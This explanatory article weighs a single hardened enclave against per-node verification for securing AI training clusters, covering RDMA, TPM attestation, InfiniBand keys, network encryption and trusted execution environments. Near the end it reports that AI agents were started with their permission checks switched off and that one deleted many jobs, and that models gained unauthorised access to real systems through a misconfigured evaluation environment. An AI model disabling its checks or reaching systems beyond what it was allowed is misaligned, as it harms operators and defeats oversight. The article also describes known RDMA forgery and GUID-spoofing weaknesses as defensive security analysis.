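# Trusting a Whole AI Training Cluster or Verifying Every Node

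## Training clusters, trust zones and the two positions

Companies train the most capable AI models on clusters, groups of thousands of servers that work together on one calculation for weeks or months. Training produces a large file of numbers, the model's weights, and anyone who steals a copy has the model. The cluster also holds the training data and the company's code. An intruder who steals none of these may still be able to sabotage the training run.

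People disagree about how best to defend such a cluster. One view is that it should form a single hardened zone, an enclave, with strict checks at its boundary and trust between the machines inside. The other is that defenders should assume breach, and plan as though an attacker already controls part of the system. On that view, every server must prove what it is and stay confined after joining. Both sides base much of their argument on the hardware.

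### What a cluster contains

A node is one server. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a technical report from Lablup, which makes cluster-management software, describes a cluster of 63 nodes, 60 for training and three spare. The cluster was used in 2025 to train Solar Open, a language model with 102 billion parameters, or weights. Each node has eight accelerators, the chips that do the training arithmetic, which are usually graphics processors (GPUs). Each accelerator has 192 gigabytes of its own fast memory, which holds the weights during training. The node also has a host processor, which runs the operating system, and network cards. Other vendors use much the same design. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) describes nodes with eight AMD accelerators, two Intel host processors and one network card per accelerator.

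Two networks connect the accelerators. Inside a Lablup node, NVIDIA's short-range link, NVLink, carries up to 1.8 terabytes a second in and out of each accelerator. The fabric connects the nodes, and the eight accelerators in each node share eight ports of 400 gigabits a second each. Counting both directions, an accelerator has about eighteen times as much bandwidth to the others in its node as to the rest of the cluster. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a newer system that also has eight accelerators per node, but with ports twice as fast.

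In the largest current machines, the fast links extend beyond a single server. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) describes an NVIDIA rack with 72 accelerators on 18 trays, each holding four accelerators and two host processors. Nine more trays hold only switches, which let any accelerator reach any other at up to 1.8 terabytes a second. If each tray counts as a node, a trust boundary around the node now crosses the fastest links in the system, whereas in the older design it crossed the slower ones.

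A cluster can also span several buildings. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes a network at Meta that connects more than 100,000 accelerators in several neighbouring buildings. One layer of switches connects the accelerators in a rack, another connects the racks in a zone, and a third connects the zones and, through a mesh, the buildings. Compared with a message within a rack, a message to another rack in the same zone takes seven times as long, one to another zone takes fifteen times as long, and one to another building takes thirty times as long.

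Storage holds the training data and the checkpoints, which are saved states from which a run can restart after a failure. Each checkpoint is also a copy of the model. The weights of a 102-billion-parameter model take up about 204 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Lablup's storage, at its rated maximum of 700 gigabytes a second, could deliver them in under a third of a second. Data moves at roughly this speed inside a cluster, which is one reason people who worry about theft focus so much on how fast data can leave.

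The management plane is the set of systems that boot, configure, schedule and repair the nodes. *High-Performance Computing Security Architecture, Threat Analysis, and Security Posture* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes it for supercomputers. Modern servers often contain a small controller that works independently of the host processor and its operating system. An administrator can use it to turn an unresponsive machine on or off remotely, or to install a different operating system, and an attacker with the same access could do the same. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a study from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, warns that a compromise of management systems can spread across a cluster.

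Guo and colleagues divide a supercomputer into four zones: computing, storage, management and access. Only the access zone, which contains the machines for user logins and data transfers, connects directly to outside networks. Operators often leave a conventional firewall off the data path because it would slow the transfers. The scheme carries over fairly well to AI data centres because supercomputer design has significantly influenced them, according to NIST's public draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026). Lablup's cluster also has physically separate networks for training, storage and management traffic. The separation is meant to stop one kind of traffic interfering with another, but Guo and colleagues recommend it as a form of access control.

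### Remote memory access and the training step

On an ordinary network, the operating systems of both machines handle each message, and either can apply its own rules to it. Remote direct memory access (RDMA) bypasses both operating systems and lets one machine read or write another's memory without involving the second machine's processor.

*MemExchange* (2026), which uses RDMA to share spare memory between servers, describes how machine A gets access to part of machine B's memory. A program on B registers that region with B's network card, which produces a key. B then sends A the key and the memory address in a message that involves both sides. After that, A's network card can send a read or write request with the address and key, and B's card carries it out. *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026) notes that RDMA has delays of microseconds, can exceed 100 gigabits a second and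 has no built-in encryption.

Bypassing the operating system also bypasses the access controls in it, as *RoCE BALBOA* (2025), a design for programmable network cards, points out. B still chooses which memory to register and who gets the key, but anyone with a valid key and the right address can then read or write without further authentication. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025) calls this arrangement suitable for trusted supercomputing clusters and risky in public clouds, where strangers share the machines. A frontier training cluster, like many supercomputers, has one owner, but it may attract more capable attackers than a typical cloud customer faces.

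Training makes heavy use of these transfers. In its simplest form, called data parallelism, several groups of accelerators each hold a copy of the weights and work on different slices of the data. A group runs the model forward on its slice, measures the error, and works backward to find the gradient: for each weight, the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error. The groups then combine their gradients in an all-reduce, an exchange that adds up everyone's numbers and returns the total to all. With N groups, gradients gᵢ and a step size η, the basic update is

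w_new = w_old − η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

Every group applies the same update, so the copies stay identical, and the next step begins.

Real runs also split the model itself. Si and colleagues explain that exchanges within a layer stay on the fastest links because computation often has to wait for these exchanges to finish. Gradient exchanges between distant groups carry much more data, but the system can often do other work while they run. A security measure that slows communication will therefore delay training more on some links than on others.

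An all-reduce cannot finish until the last participant has contributed, so the length of a step depends on the slowest node. If each of a thousand nodes independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of running late on a given step, at least one will run late on about 63 per cent of steps. *FlashMoE* (2025) reports that on 32 GPUs, a 95th-percentile exchange took 1.32 times as long as the mean. Lablup cites research by Wu and colleagues on clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs, where 59 per cent of large jobs had slow nodes, with an average delay of about 35 per cent.

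Nodes also fail outright. Lablup cites Meta's count of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs, or roughly one every three hours. Operators commonly respond by excluding a suspect node from the job. A cluster's membership therefore changes during a run, and any scheme that checks nodes when they join has to handle nodes that join at inconvenient times.

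### Zero trust in NIST's definition

The case for checking every node draws on zero trust, a security approach in which a machine's place on the network gives it no right of access. The idea grew out of office networks, where companies had put a firewall around the internal network and trusted whoever was inside, so an attacker who got past the firewall could move about freely. In 2004 the Jericho Forum publicised the case against relying on such perimeters, and John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, later coined the term "zero trust".

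The standard American reference is NIST Special Publication 800-207, by Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), *Zero Trust Architecture*. They define zero trust as a set of ideas for making accurate, least-privilege decisions on each request "in the face of a network viewed as compromised". Their seven tenets, in paraphrase, are:

1. All data sources and computing services count as resources to protect.
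2. The organisation secures all communication, wherever on the network it takes place.
3. It grants access to individual resources session by session, with no more privilege than the task needs.
4. A dynamic policy determines access, using the requester's identity, the state of the device and sometimes its behaviour or surroundings.
5. The organisation monitors the integrity and security of all its devices and trusts none of them inherently.
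6. Authentication and authorisation come before access, and the organisation keeps re-evaluating trust afterwards.
7. It collects as much information as it can about devices, traffic and requests, and uses it to improve security.

Rose and colleagues call these tenets an ideal, and accept that a given organisation may not implement all of them fully. The third tenet also allows the requester to have been evaluated only "sometime recently", so long as access to one resource does not automatically open another. In a training cluster, a session could plausibly begin when connections are set up at the start of a job. Zero trust would then not require a new decision for every write to remote memory, though the sixth tenet would still require some reassessment while the job runs.

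A policy decision point decides whether to grant a request, based on factors such as the requester's identity and the patch level of its device. A policy enforcement point between the requester and the resource opens, monitors and eventually closes the connection. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Network and Environment Pillar* gives an example in which a device tries to reach resources outside its assigned scope, and the network automatically blocks the connection and raises an alert.

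NIST calls the area behind the enforcement point the implicit trust zone. Rose and colleagues compare it to an airport boarding area, where passengers, staff and aircrew mix and are all trusted because they have passed the security checkpoint. Because the checkpoint can do nothing about what happens beyond it, they argue that the zone must be as small as possible, with checks placed close to the things they protect.

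### The enclave gateway and the size of the zone

NIST has not entirely rejected the single hardened enclave. Rose and colleagues describe the enclave gateway model as one of their deployment models. It puts the gateway at the boundary of a group of resources, such as a data centre, instead of in front of each one. They recommend it for resources that cannot have individual gateways, and say that such groups usually serve a single business function.

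A training cluster fits that description fairly well. It has one main function, and FAI finds that the points where a defender would inspect traffic or enforce a rule "simply don't exist in accelerator fabrics". Someone who wants a hard boundary and trust among the machines inside it can therefore claim to follow a model from the zero trust literature. But Rose and colleagues note that the gateway protects a collection of resources and may be unable to protect each one individually. Their model also mainly concerns requests from outside. The training dispute is largely about what happens when one member of the enclave starts attacking the others, and traffic between members does not pass through a gateway at the boundary.

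So the two sides can agree that a trusted zone must exist somewhere and still disagree about how large it may be. The main choices for a training cluster are these:

| Trusted zone | Where the last check sits | What shares trust behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Site | The facility's outside connections | All systems on the site |
| Cluster | The gateway to the training cluster | All nodes, whatever job they run |
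| Job | Admission to a particular training run | The nodes working on that run |
| Node | The edge of each server | One host processor and its accelerators |
| Accelerator | The chip itself | The parts of one chip, without its host |

The rows sometimes overlap. When one run fills nearly the whole cluster, as on Lablup's, a zone around the job is almost the same as a zone around the cluster. The management plane applies to every row, since a boundary around each node gives little protection if one administrator's account can install a new operating system on all of them.

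A design can also use several boundaries at once. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft meant to defend against attacks by the most capable states, puts the whole development network behind an air gap, with no connection to outside networks. Systems with direct access to the most sensitive weights sit inside that network in smaller enclaves, each in a single facility. Each accelerator in an enclave must be able to deny its own host access to protected memory.

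### The two positions

The best case for the enclave is that a training cluster has one owner, one main task and little need to send out much data, so a defender can concentrate people and money on a boundary narrow enough to control. The machines inside depend on fast exchanges and wait for one another at every step, so extra checks risk slowing the whole run. Those checks also add complicated software that can itself fail or be attacked. A hardware limit on how fast data can leave would slow theft even if a machine inside were already compromised.

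The best case for per-node verification is that no boundary will keep every attacker out throughout a long training run. A cluster has thousands of servers with components from many suppliers, and administrators must be able to repair them. If the machines inside trust one another, the cluster is only as secure as its weakest node. Each node should therefore prove its identity and state, for instance by attestation, in which the hardware signs a report of which device it is and what software it started with. Each node should also have access only to what its work requires.

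People in this debate tend to conflate the claim that a cluster's boundary should be hard to breach with the claim that such a boundary is enough. Few on either side have reason to deny the first. Advocates of zero trust reject the second, and Rose and colleagues expect most organisations to combine perimeter defences with zero trust. Thiergart and colleagues want both a stricter boundary than usual and less trust inside it.

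A hard boundary around a cluster does not establish that the inside can be trusted. It may stop attacks from the internet but do nothing about a dishonest administrator or a network card that arrived with altered firmware. How likely these threats are depends on the attacker, the staff and the suppliers.

Inside checks are worth having, roughly, when p × r × L is greater than c, where p is the chance that an attacker gains control of a node during a run, L is the damage that would follow without the checks, r is the share of that damage they would prevent, and c is the burden they add in lost speed and extra labour. Someone can think p is uncomfortably high and still oppose a particular check because r is small. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), a paper on AI agents in supercomputing, describes such a case, in which an agent with valid credentials can still act outside its task after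 an attacker hijacks it. A node that passed every test when it started could go wrong in the same way.

The boundary also affects the sum because it changes L. A tight limit on outgoing data reduces the expected loss from theft, which weakens the case for inside checks whose only purpose is to stop theft. It does much less to prevent sabotage, because an attacker who wants to corrupt the gradients does not need to send anything out of the building.

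## What checking every node involves

Vendors and advocates use "zero trust" for different things. In Balaban's *Micro-Segment the Metal* (2025), a guide published by the Cloud Security Alliance, it largely means requiring a physical server to prove what software it booted before it joins a sensitive part of the network. An NVIDIA deployment guide uses it for a server that can reach the data centre only through a separately managed network card. The designers of Ultra Ethernet, a new networking standard for AI clusters, use it for traffic that stays encrypted as it crosses the switches. NVIDIA also uses it for systems that hide a model's weights from the server's own operating system.

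The four grades of per-node verification are admission, confinement, encrypted traffic and distrust of the host. A company can adopt some without the others, so "we verify every node" may mean anything from checking nodes at start-up to preventing the cluster's administrators from reading the model.

### Grade one: admission

Admission checks happen before a node joins a job and rely on two features of the start-up process. With secure boot, the firmware runs only programs with an approved signature. With measured boot, it records a hash of each program before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the program changes.

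The hashes go into a trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip with its own private keys. Software cannot write a value of its choice into the TPM's boot registers. It can only extend them:

new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two values end to end. The result depends on every measurement and on their order. An altered boot loader cannot remove its own measurement from the result, because the firmware measured it before the boot loader ran.

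NVIDIA's *Measured Boot Attestation* (2026) describes how the company's Infra Controller, which manages fleets of servers, uses these registers:

1. The server boots into a small discovery image, and a program in that image contacts the controller.
2. The program presents a certificate for the server's TPM. The controller checks it against manufacturers' certificates that an administrator has installed.
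3. The controller sends a challenge that only the genuine TPM can solve.
4. The program returns the solution and the register values.
5. The controller compares those values with "golden" values for the same make, model and firmware version.
6. If everything matches, the controller issues the certificates that the server needs for further communication. If not, the program tries again once a minute, for up to ten years.

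The reliability of these checks depends heavily on where the golden values come from. NVIDIA's controller takes them from the first machine it encounters, an approach known as trust on first use, which relies on nobody having tampered with that machine. If the first server of a given type arrived with altered firmware, the controller would use that firmware as the standard for the rest.

A match also shows only that the machine is in the recorded state, which may not be safe. In NVIDIA's worked example, from a Dell server, the registers show that secure boot was off. If an operator accepted those values as golden, the server would keep passing the check with secure boot off.

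Manufacturers can publish reference values, but NVIDIA's *TPM Reference Measurements* covers only registers that stay the same across machines and configurations. In NVIDIA's 2025 list, those are the registers for the basic firmware and the secure boot policy. The boot loaders and the partition table have no published reference, so the operator has to decide what their values should be.

A server also contains several smaller computers. Measured boot in NVIDIA's controller covers neither firmware outside the main boot system nor data processing units (DPUs), which are network cards with their own processors and operating systems. Newer devices can attest separately. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists several generations of network card, a DPU and a switch chip that support this. An operator who uses this check trusts NVIDIA both to vouch for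 the devices and to supply the correct values to compare them with.

Admission can also fail because operators tire of approving updates. Register values change often, and each legitimate update may need someone's approval. The controller therefore has a setting that approves every report from every machine on a site. NVIDIA warns that this setting enforces no particular values, but an operator with a thousand stalled servers may well be tempted to use it.

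### Grade two: confinement

Confinement limits what a node can reach after it has joined. A training node needs to reach only the other nodes in its job, some storage and a few services, so the network should block everything else.

The rules need to be enforced somewhere a compromised node cannot change them. Balaban puts much of the enforcement on the server, which checks the identity of each calling service before passing on its traffic. That limits an attacker who has taken over one program, but an attacker who controls the server's operating system could switch the checks off. NVIDIA's deployment guide instead puts enforcement in the DPU, which administrators manage over a separate network. *Zero trust ingredients for a modern data center* (Newburn, 2023) also proposes giving storage credentials to the DPU, so that an intruder on the server has none to steal.

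In an Ethernet cluster, the switch can do some of the checking. Oracle, which rents out GPU clusters, describes a setup in which a server has no access to the fabric until it authenticates. The switch port then admits it only to its assigned cluster. NVIDIA's *Network Isolation* describes a similar default, in which a server whose configuration is unknown stays on an administrative network.

In InfiniBand, a networking technology common in supercomputers, a program called the subnet manager configures the whole network. Each network card reports a 64-bit identifier, its GUID, and the operator tells the subnet manager which GUIDs belong to which partition. The subnet manager then writes a 16-bit partition key into the card and, if the operator has enabled switch enforcement, into the switch port it connects to. Each data packet carries a partition key, and the hardware discards packets whose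 key does not match.

Fifteen bits of the key identify the partition. The remaining bit marks the member as full or limited, and limited members cannot exchange packets with one another. Oracle gives customers' machines limited membership in the default partition, which connects every device to the subnet manager, so the machines can reach the manager but not each other. Training nodes need full membership in their job's partition because they have to exchange gradients.

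The scheme depends on the GUID being genuine. NVIDIA has written that hard-coded GUIDs make spoofing "nearly impossible", but Oracle found that a customer with root access (full administrative control of a server) could change them. NVIDIA's security guide also warns that an untrusted card could report a false GUID. If two cards report the same GUID, the subnet manager may disable both, so an attacker could disconnect a legitimate node by copying its GUID.

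Oracle records every GUID at the factory and gives the subnet manager a complete map of which device belongs at the end of each cable. A card that reports the wrong GUID then loses only its own connection. Technicians often replace parts in a large training cluster, so the map needs frequent updates, which Oracle has automated.

An attacker could also try to impersonate the subnet manager and change the partitions. To prevent this, each device accepts configuration changes only with a 64-bit management key. Oracle gives every device a different key and changes the keys daily. Its network cards also block customers' servers from sending these management commands.

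The fast links between accelerators need their own partitions, because rules on the InfiniBand fabric don't affect traffic that never leaves the rack. NVIDIA's *NVLink Partitioning* explains that all the GPUs in one NVLink partition may share memory, and that a partition can cover a whole rack of 72.

Confining a training job to a partition can keep it apart from other jobs, but does much less to protect nodes in the same job from one another. An operator could draw smaller partitions around the groups of nodes that exchange data, but would have to redraw them whenever a spare replaced a failed node.

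### Why InfiniBand keys do not authenticate the sender

InfiniBand's keys are access tokens that play no part in cryptographic operations, according to NVIDIA's *Security Overview and Guidelines* for InfiniBand.

In cryptographic authentication, the sender computes a tag from a secret and the contents of a message. The sender transmits the tag but not the secret, and the tag is valid only for that message. An InfiniBand key, however, travels unencrypted in the packet and works in any other packet, so someone who reads it from a cable or guesses it can use it to forge packets. InfiniBand packets also carry checksums, which catch accidental damage but don't stop a forger, who can compute a correct one.

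Partition keys can still be effective against a compromised server because the switch has its own list of permitted keys, which the server cannot edit. Keeping the partition numbers secret would add little, since there are only 32,768 possible values. An attacker who controls the switch can bypass this protection.

Memory keys, which control remote direct memory access (RDMA), are more exposed. The receiving server's network card checks the key on each request, and NVIDIA notes that even an attacker with root access to that server cannot disable this check. But the check does not cryptographically verify who sent the request.

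Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues (2021), in *ReDMArk*, showed how attackers could exploit this. A forged write to remote memory needs the right connection number, packet sequence number, memory address and memory key. These would be hard to guess if they were random, but often they were not. The list of flaws that Taranov and Rothenberger published with their code includes:

- weak randomness in memory keys, and a shared key generator that started from a fixed state
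- memory regions allocated one after another
- connection numbers that increased in order
- a fixed first sequence number

Taranov (2021) found ten vulnerabilities and implemented six attacks. The attacks let an attacker impersonate another machine, access memory without authorisation and disrupt connections. Some worked from an ordinary machine on the network, without control of a switch or cable.

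*NeVerMore* (2022) found that a user without administrative rights on a server could bypass the operating system's protections and inject packets into any RDMA connection on the same network controller. The packets do not include the identity of the connection they came from, and Taranov proposed adding it to the packet format.

These results are several years old, and manufacturers can fix predictable numbers with better software. But the protocol itself lacks encryption and authentication, and NVIDIA's more recent guide still describes the keys as tokens. A compromised node in a training cluster also holds genuine keys to some of its peers' memory, so it would need forgery only to reach memory that those peers had opened to another node.

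One proposed defence, *Bedrock* (Xing, Hsu et al., 2022), uses programmable switches to check where packets came from and what they may access. Another, *sRDMA* (Taranov, Rothenberger et al., 2020), has the network cards authenticate and encrypt the traffic, an approach the industry has since adopted.

### Grade three: encrypted traffic between nodes

With authenticated encryption, the sending card encrypts a packet and attaches a tag computed with a secret key. The receiving card recomputes the tag and drops the packet if the tags differ. Someone without the key cannot read the packet or forge one.

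Several protocols do this, and they protect different parts of the route. MACsec encrypts each link separately, so every switch along the way decrypts the traffic and the operator has to trust all of them. IPsec can encrypt from one end to the other across an Internet Protocol network, so it can protect RDMA over Ethernet but not native InfiniBand. Ultra Ethernet adds encryption that can follow the boundaries of a job. Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI* argues that large clusters need all three. The argument is reasonable, but the article promotes Rambus, which sells designs for all three.

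*Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (Hoefler, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) describes how the newest of these works. A management service places a group of network endpoints in a "secure domain", which may cover one job or several, and gives every member the same secret key. The sending card uses that key directly or derives another from it, for instance by combining it with the sender's address. It then encrypts the packet with a 256-bit key and adds a 16-byte tag. The receiving card checks the tag. The packet's job number determines whether the packet may use a particular queue or region of memory, so a trusted service has to assign the job numbers.

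Each packet also needs a number that never repeats under the same key, or the encryption becomes unsafe. Ultra Ethernet limits a key to between 2²⁷ and 2³⁴·⁵ packets, depending on the security assumptions. A card sending 4,096-byte packets at 400 gigabits a second would reach the lower limit in about 11 seconds and the upper one in about 33 minutes. The keys therefore have to change many times during a run of several weeks, and the cards can derive new ones automatically.

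An attacker might also record a valid packet and send it again later. Its tag would still be correct, so the receiver has to recognise it as old. Ultra Ethernet does this with sequence numbers. The numbers would eventually repeat, so two machines must close and reopen an encrypted connection after two billion packets. They agree on a safe starting number each time.

A valid tag shows that the sender belongs to the group sharing the key, but any member that can read the group's key could derive another member's key and impersonate that member. The risk depends largely on whether the group's key stays inside the network card, where a compromised operating system cannot reach it.

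Giving every pair of cards its own key would limit the damage, but the number of keys grows quickly. In a cluster of 16,000 cards, each card would need 15,999 keys, and the cluster would need about 128 million different keys. *EESP Stateless Encryption* (2026), an Internet Engineering Task Force draft, notes that storing a separate key for every connection can strain a device's memory. It proposes deriving keys when needed and lists supercomputing clusters as one use.

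Ultra Ethernet does not require operators to trust the switches with the contents of packets. However, switches can mark packets as delayed by congestion, and the tag does not cover those marks, so a malicious switch could slow a run by reporting congestion that did not exist. It could also drop packets.

This kind of encryption is optional in Ultra Ethernet, and its effect on speed depends heavily on whether the network card encrypts in hardware. Rambus offers chip designs that it says handle up to 1.6 terabits a second. Even when the encryption works perfectly, a compromised node with a valid key can send its peers corrupted gradients with correct authentication tags.

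### Grade four: distrust of the host

In an ordinary server, anyone who controls the operating system can read what is in the accelerators' memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to prevent this. According to Newburn's slides, the host has full access to NVIDIA's H100 accelerator in normal mode. In confidential mode, the accelerator's driver runs inside a protected virtual machine, data travels encrypted between the two, and the host can neither read nor write it.

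The weights arrive at the node encrypted, and NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes how the node gets the key. A program in the protected virtual machine collects signed reports from the processor and the accelerator and sends them to a key broker outside the node. The broker passes them to an attestation service, which compares them with known-good values and may ask NVIDIA or Intel to check the reports from the hardware they make. If the reports pass, the broker issues a token, which the program uses to request the key. The software then decrypts the model inside the protected memory.

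A node that fails this check never receives the key, so an intruder there finds only encrypted weights. If the admission check is the only protection, a node that passes has readable weights in memory, and an administrator can copy them.

In NVIDIA's system, both the accelerator and the protected virtual machine on the host processor can read the weights. A stricter design would decrypt them only on the accelerator, which would leave less software to trust but make the model harder to load and save.

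NVIDIA designed this process for companies that run finished models on someone else's machines. In a frontier training cluster, the model's owner often operates the hardware as well, so it needs to guard against its own administrators. If those administrators can also change the known-good values or the key broker's rules, they can approve an altered system and obtain the key. The company would have to put other people in charge of those values and rules.

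Training also continually moves data out of the TEE, sending checkpoints to storage and gradients to other nodes. NVIDIA's design leaves network security to the application, so a cluster that relied on TEEs alone could still expose this data on the network. The network card is another difficulty because RDMA normally lets it read and write accelerator memory directly. Hoefler and colleagues point to TDISP, a standard for connecting devices securely to a TEE, as the complement to their network encryption.

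Newer hardware encrypts more of the path that data travels. VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, announced in January 2026, encrypts the connections among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, including the NVLink fabric. Traffic between racks still needs separate protection.

Operators of these systems have to trust the chip maker's design, firmware and certificates, as well as all the software inside the TEE. NVIDIA acknowledges that a TEE does not fix vulnerabilities in that software, and that whoever runs the machine can always shut it down. Attackers with physical access to the hardware may have further options. A TEE can also hinder defenders, because it prevents a security team looking for an intruder from reading memory, just as it does a dishonest administrator.

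### One check or many

A check at admission can be out of date by the second week of a run. NVIDIA's controller attests a server when it enters the fleet and again when a customer returns it, but not routinely while the customer is using it. A reliable node might therefore run for two months after passing one check, while a node that kept breaking down and returning to the pool would pass many.

Repeating the same attestation during a run can miss later attacks because the boot registers record how the machine started. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the running operating system can take control without changing those registers, so the server will continue to report the same values. Detecting that kind of attack requires measuring the running system or restarting it from known software, which interrupts training.

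Confinement works continuously because the hardware checks each packet, but the lists it checks them against can be wrong. According to NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Partitioning* (2026), the controller compares actual partition membership with what was intended every 60 seconds by default and corrects any differences. In that time, a node wrongly added to a partition could move 3 terabytes through one 400-gigabit port, enough for about fourteen copies of the 102-billion-parameter model described earlier.

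Repeated checks also need a reliable source of information. NVIDIA's *Operational Principles* rules out monitoring through the server's own operating system, because a compromised one could send false reports. The controller uses the DPU and the server's management interface instead, so the monitoring is only as trustworthy as the management plane.

An operator can use encryption keys to act on what the monitoring finds. Ultra Ethernet's management service can remove a node from a secure domain and change the key, so that the node can no longer read the group's traffic or send valid packets. The operator could also require fresh evidence of a node's health before each key change. That would come close to the continuing reassessment in NIST's sixth tenet, though each exclusion would interrupt the run. A TEE's memory protection lasts throughout the run, but the key broker cannot take back a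 key it has already released.

| Grade | What the node presents | Who checks it, and when | What the node may then do | What the operator must still trust | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Admission | TPM certificate, solved challenge and boot measurements | A controller, usually before the node joins | Join the cluster or job | TPM maker, golden values and the people who approve them | An attacker takes over the node after it has booted |
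| 2. Confinement | Port or card identity, and a partition key in each packet | Switch, network card or DPU, on every packet | Reach its job's peers and storage | Subnet manager, switches, and card or DPU firmware | The node attacks peers in its own partition |
| 3. Encrypted traffic | A tag on each packet, made with a secret key | The receiving network card, on every packet | Exchange data with others in the secure domain | Key service, network cards and every member that holds the key | A compromised member sends harmful data with valid tags |
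| 4. Distrust of the host | Signed reports from the processor and accelerator | An attestation service, before the broker releases the key | Decrypt and use the weights inside the TEE | Chip maker, key broker and the software inside the TEE | A flaw in the protected software exposes the weights |

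## The argument for trusting the inside of the cluster

A company can favour a single hardened zone without believing that every machine inside it is safe. The argument is mainly about where a security team should spend its time and money, and it runs roughly like this:

1. The nodes in one training run have one owner and hold equally sensitive data, so walls between them protect little.
2. Few paths cross the cluster's boundary, so defenders can control all of them.
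3. The fabric has no practical place to inspect traffic.
4. A company can make the boundary strong enough.
5. The company should therefore put most of its effort into the boundary.

Much of the written support comes from supercomputing, where operators also have to reconcile security with very fast internal networks.

### One owner and equal sensitivity

In a public cloud, internal security barriers mostly keep customers apart. A frontier training cluster may have only one customer, and FAI studies only data centres with a single owner and a single tenant that train frontier models. Barriers inside such a cluster also do less to keep the model secret, because in data parallelism every group of accelerators holds all the weights. An intruder who controls one group therefore gains little by breaking into another.

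Barriers between nodes in the same group could do more, because losing one node is not as bad as losing all of them, even if they are equally sensitive. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, while the eight accelerators in one of Lablup's nodes have about 1.5 terabytes of memory between them. No single node could hold the whole model, so an intruder on one node would have to get the rest from its neighbours, which is much easier if they trust that node.

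NIST's guidance for supercomputers partly treats the nodes as a unit. *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, public draft, May 2025) adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls to these machines. Control CA-9 normally requires an organisation to authorise and document the connections between parts of a system. The draft counts all four zones of a supercomputer as one component. The operator can class connections between a job's processes on different nodes as authorised, provided they stay inside the computing zone.

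NIST published the final version of its *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* on 4 May 2026. Like the draft, it tailors 60 controls, but NIST may have reworded some of them, so the draft's wording on a particular control may not be NIST's current position.

CA-9 is largely a documentation requirement. As jobs start and stop, a cluster opens and closes too many internal connections to document each one usefully. Authorising them as a class is sensible, but it is not evidence that the nodes are safe from one another. The draft also keeps some internal restrictions. Users may enter only the nodes that the scheduler has assigned to them, and a privilege in one zone must not automatically carry over to another.

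The draft also has a modest security target. Guo and colleagues started from NIST's moderate baseline so that the guidance would suit a wide range of supercomputers. That baseline is meant for systems where a breach would do serious but not catastrophic harm. FAI recommends that AI data centres start from the high-impact baseline.

Even when a cluster has a single owner, the people and software inside it may not act in the owner's interest. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's summary of a long company document, describes an incident on a cluster with very sensitive resources. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task, and some old instructions led it to start more agents with their permission checks switched off. One of these agents deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes it meant to delete only its own, but the company had no monitoring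 record to confirm this. The agents were already inside the boundary, and Anthropic discovered the problem only because of the deletions.

The model's owner may not own the machines. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts corporate espionage teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the attackers that Anthropic has committed to resisting. All three companies offer Anthropic's models on their cloud platforms. A company that trains on rented machines has to consider the cloud provider's staff as possible insiders, though none of this is evidence that any of the three would spy on a customer.

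### Few paths across the boundary

Under the draft overlay, outside users still enter through the access zone, while administrators reach the management zone through a separate, approved gateway. If a training cluster follows this plan, defenders can concentrate their best people and tools on fairly few machines.

The draft's guidance on logins also relies on a strong check at entry. Two enhancements to control IA-2 require multi-factor authentication, such as a password and a physical key, to enter the system. People may then connect from node to node under the same identity without repeating this step. Anyone who switches identity must authenticate again, and an organisation can require a fresh check at each zone.

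This relaxes only the repeated check on a person. Guo and colleagues did not change the basic IA-2 control or IA-3, which covers identifying and authenticating devices, so an operator can't cite the draft as permission to let an unidentified machine join the cluster.

Some universities apply similar reasoning to security agents, the monitoring programs that organisations install on their computers. Texas A&M exempts compute nodes from running them when the nodes can be reached only through access nodes. The *SPS Policy on Endpoint Detection and Response (EDR) and Vulnerability Assessment Scanning*, from a unit of the University of California, San Diego, instead bases exemptions on the harm that an agent does. The owner of a high-performance system that an agent slows down can apply for an exemption, but has to justify it, propose other safeguards and say how long it should last.

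Texas A&M's condition is hard to meet because firmware updates, replacement parts and management commands reach compute nodes by other routes, even though the access node may be the only way for a user to log in. An agent on the access node would not detect a network card that arrived with altered firmware, though it would detect the use of a stolen password. Purdue University's *High Performance Computing (HPC) Security (S-33)* addresses part of this problem by requiring separate management, compute and storage networks, and log collection from management interfaces as well as login nodes.

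Companies may also have more exits than they realise. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the company's limits on outbound traffic as a "forcing function" for understanding how data was leaving its internal systems. This suggests that Anthropic did not already have a short and complete list of exits.

A path that was meant to be closed can also be left open by mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models had reached the internet because a third party's evaluation environment was misconfigured. A similar mistake in a training cluster could open a path out of it.

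### No practical place to inspect traffic

Companies usually inspect traffic where it enters or leaves a network. In a training cluster, most traffic travels between machines inside, and FAI finds that this makes conventional segmentation and inline inspection less useful. It surveys widely used security standards, including NIST's main catalogue and ISO 27001, and concludes that none of them was designed for AI training. It also warns that monitoring techniques from ordinary corporate networks may be infeasible at the speed of a training cluster's traffic.

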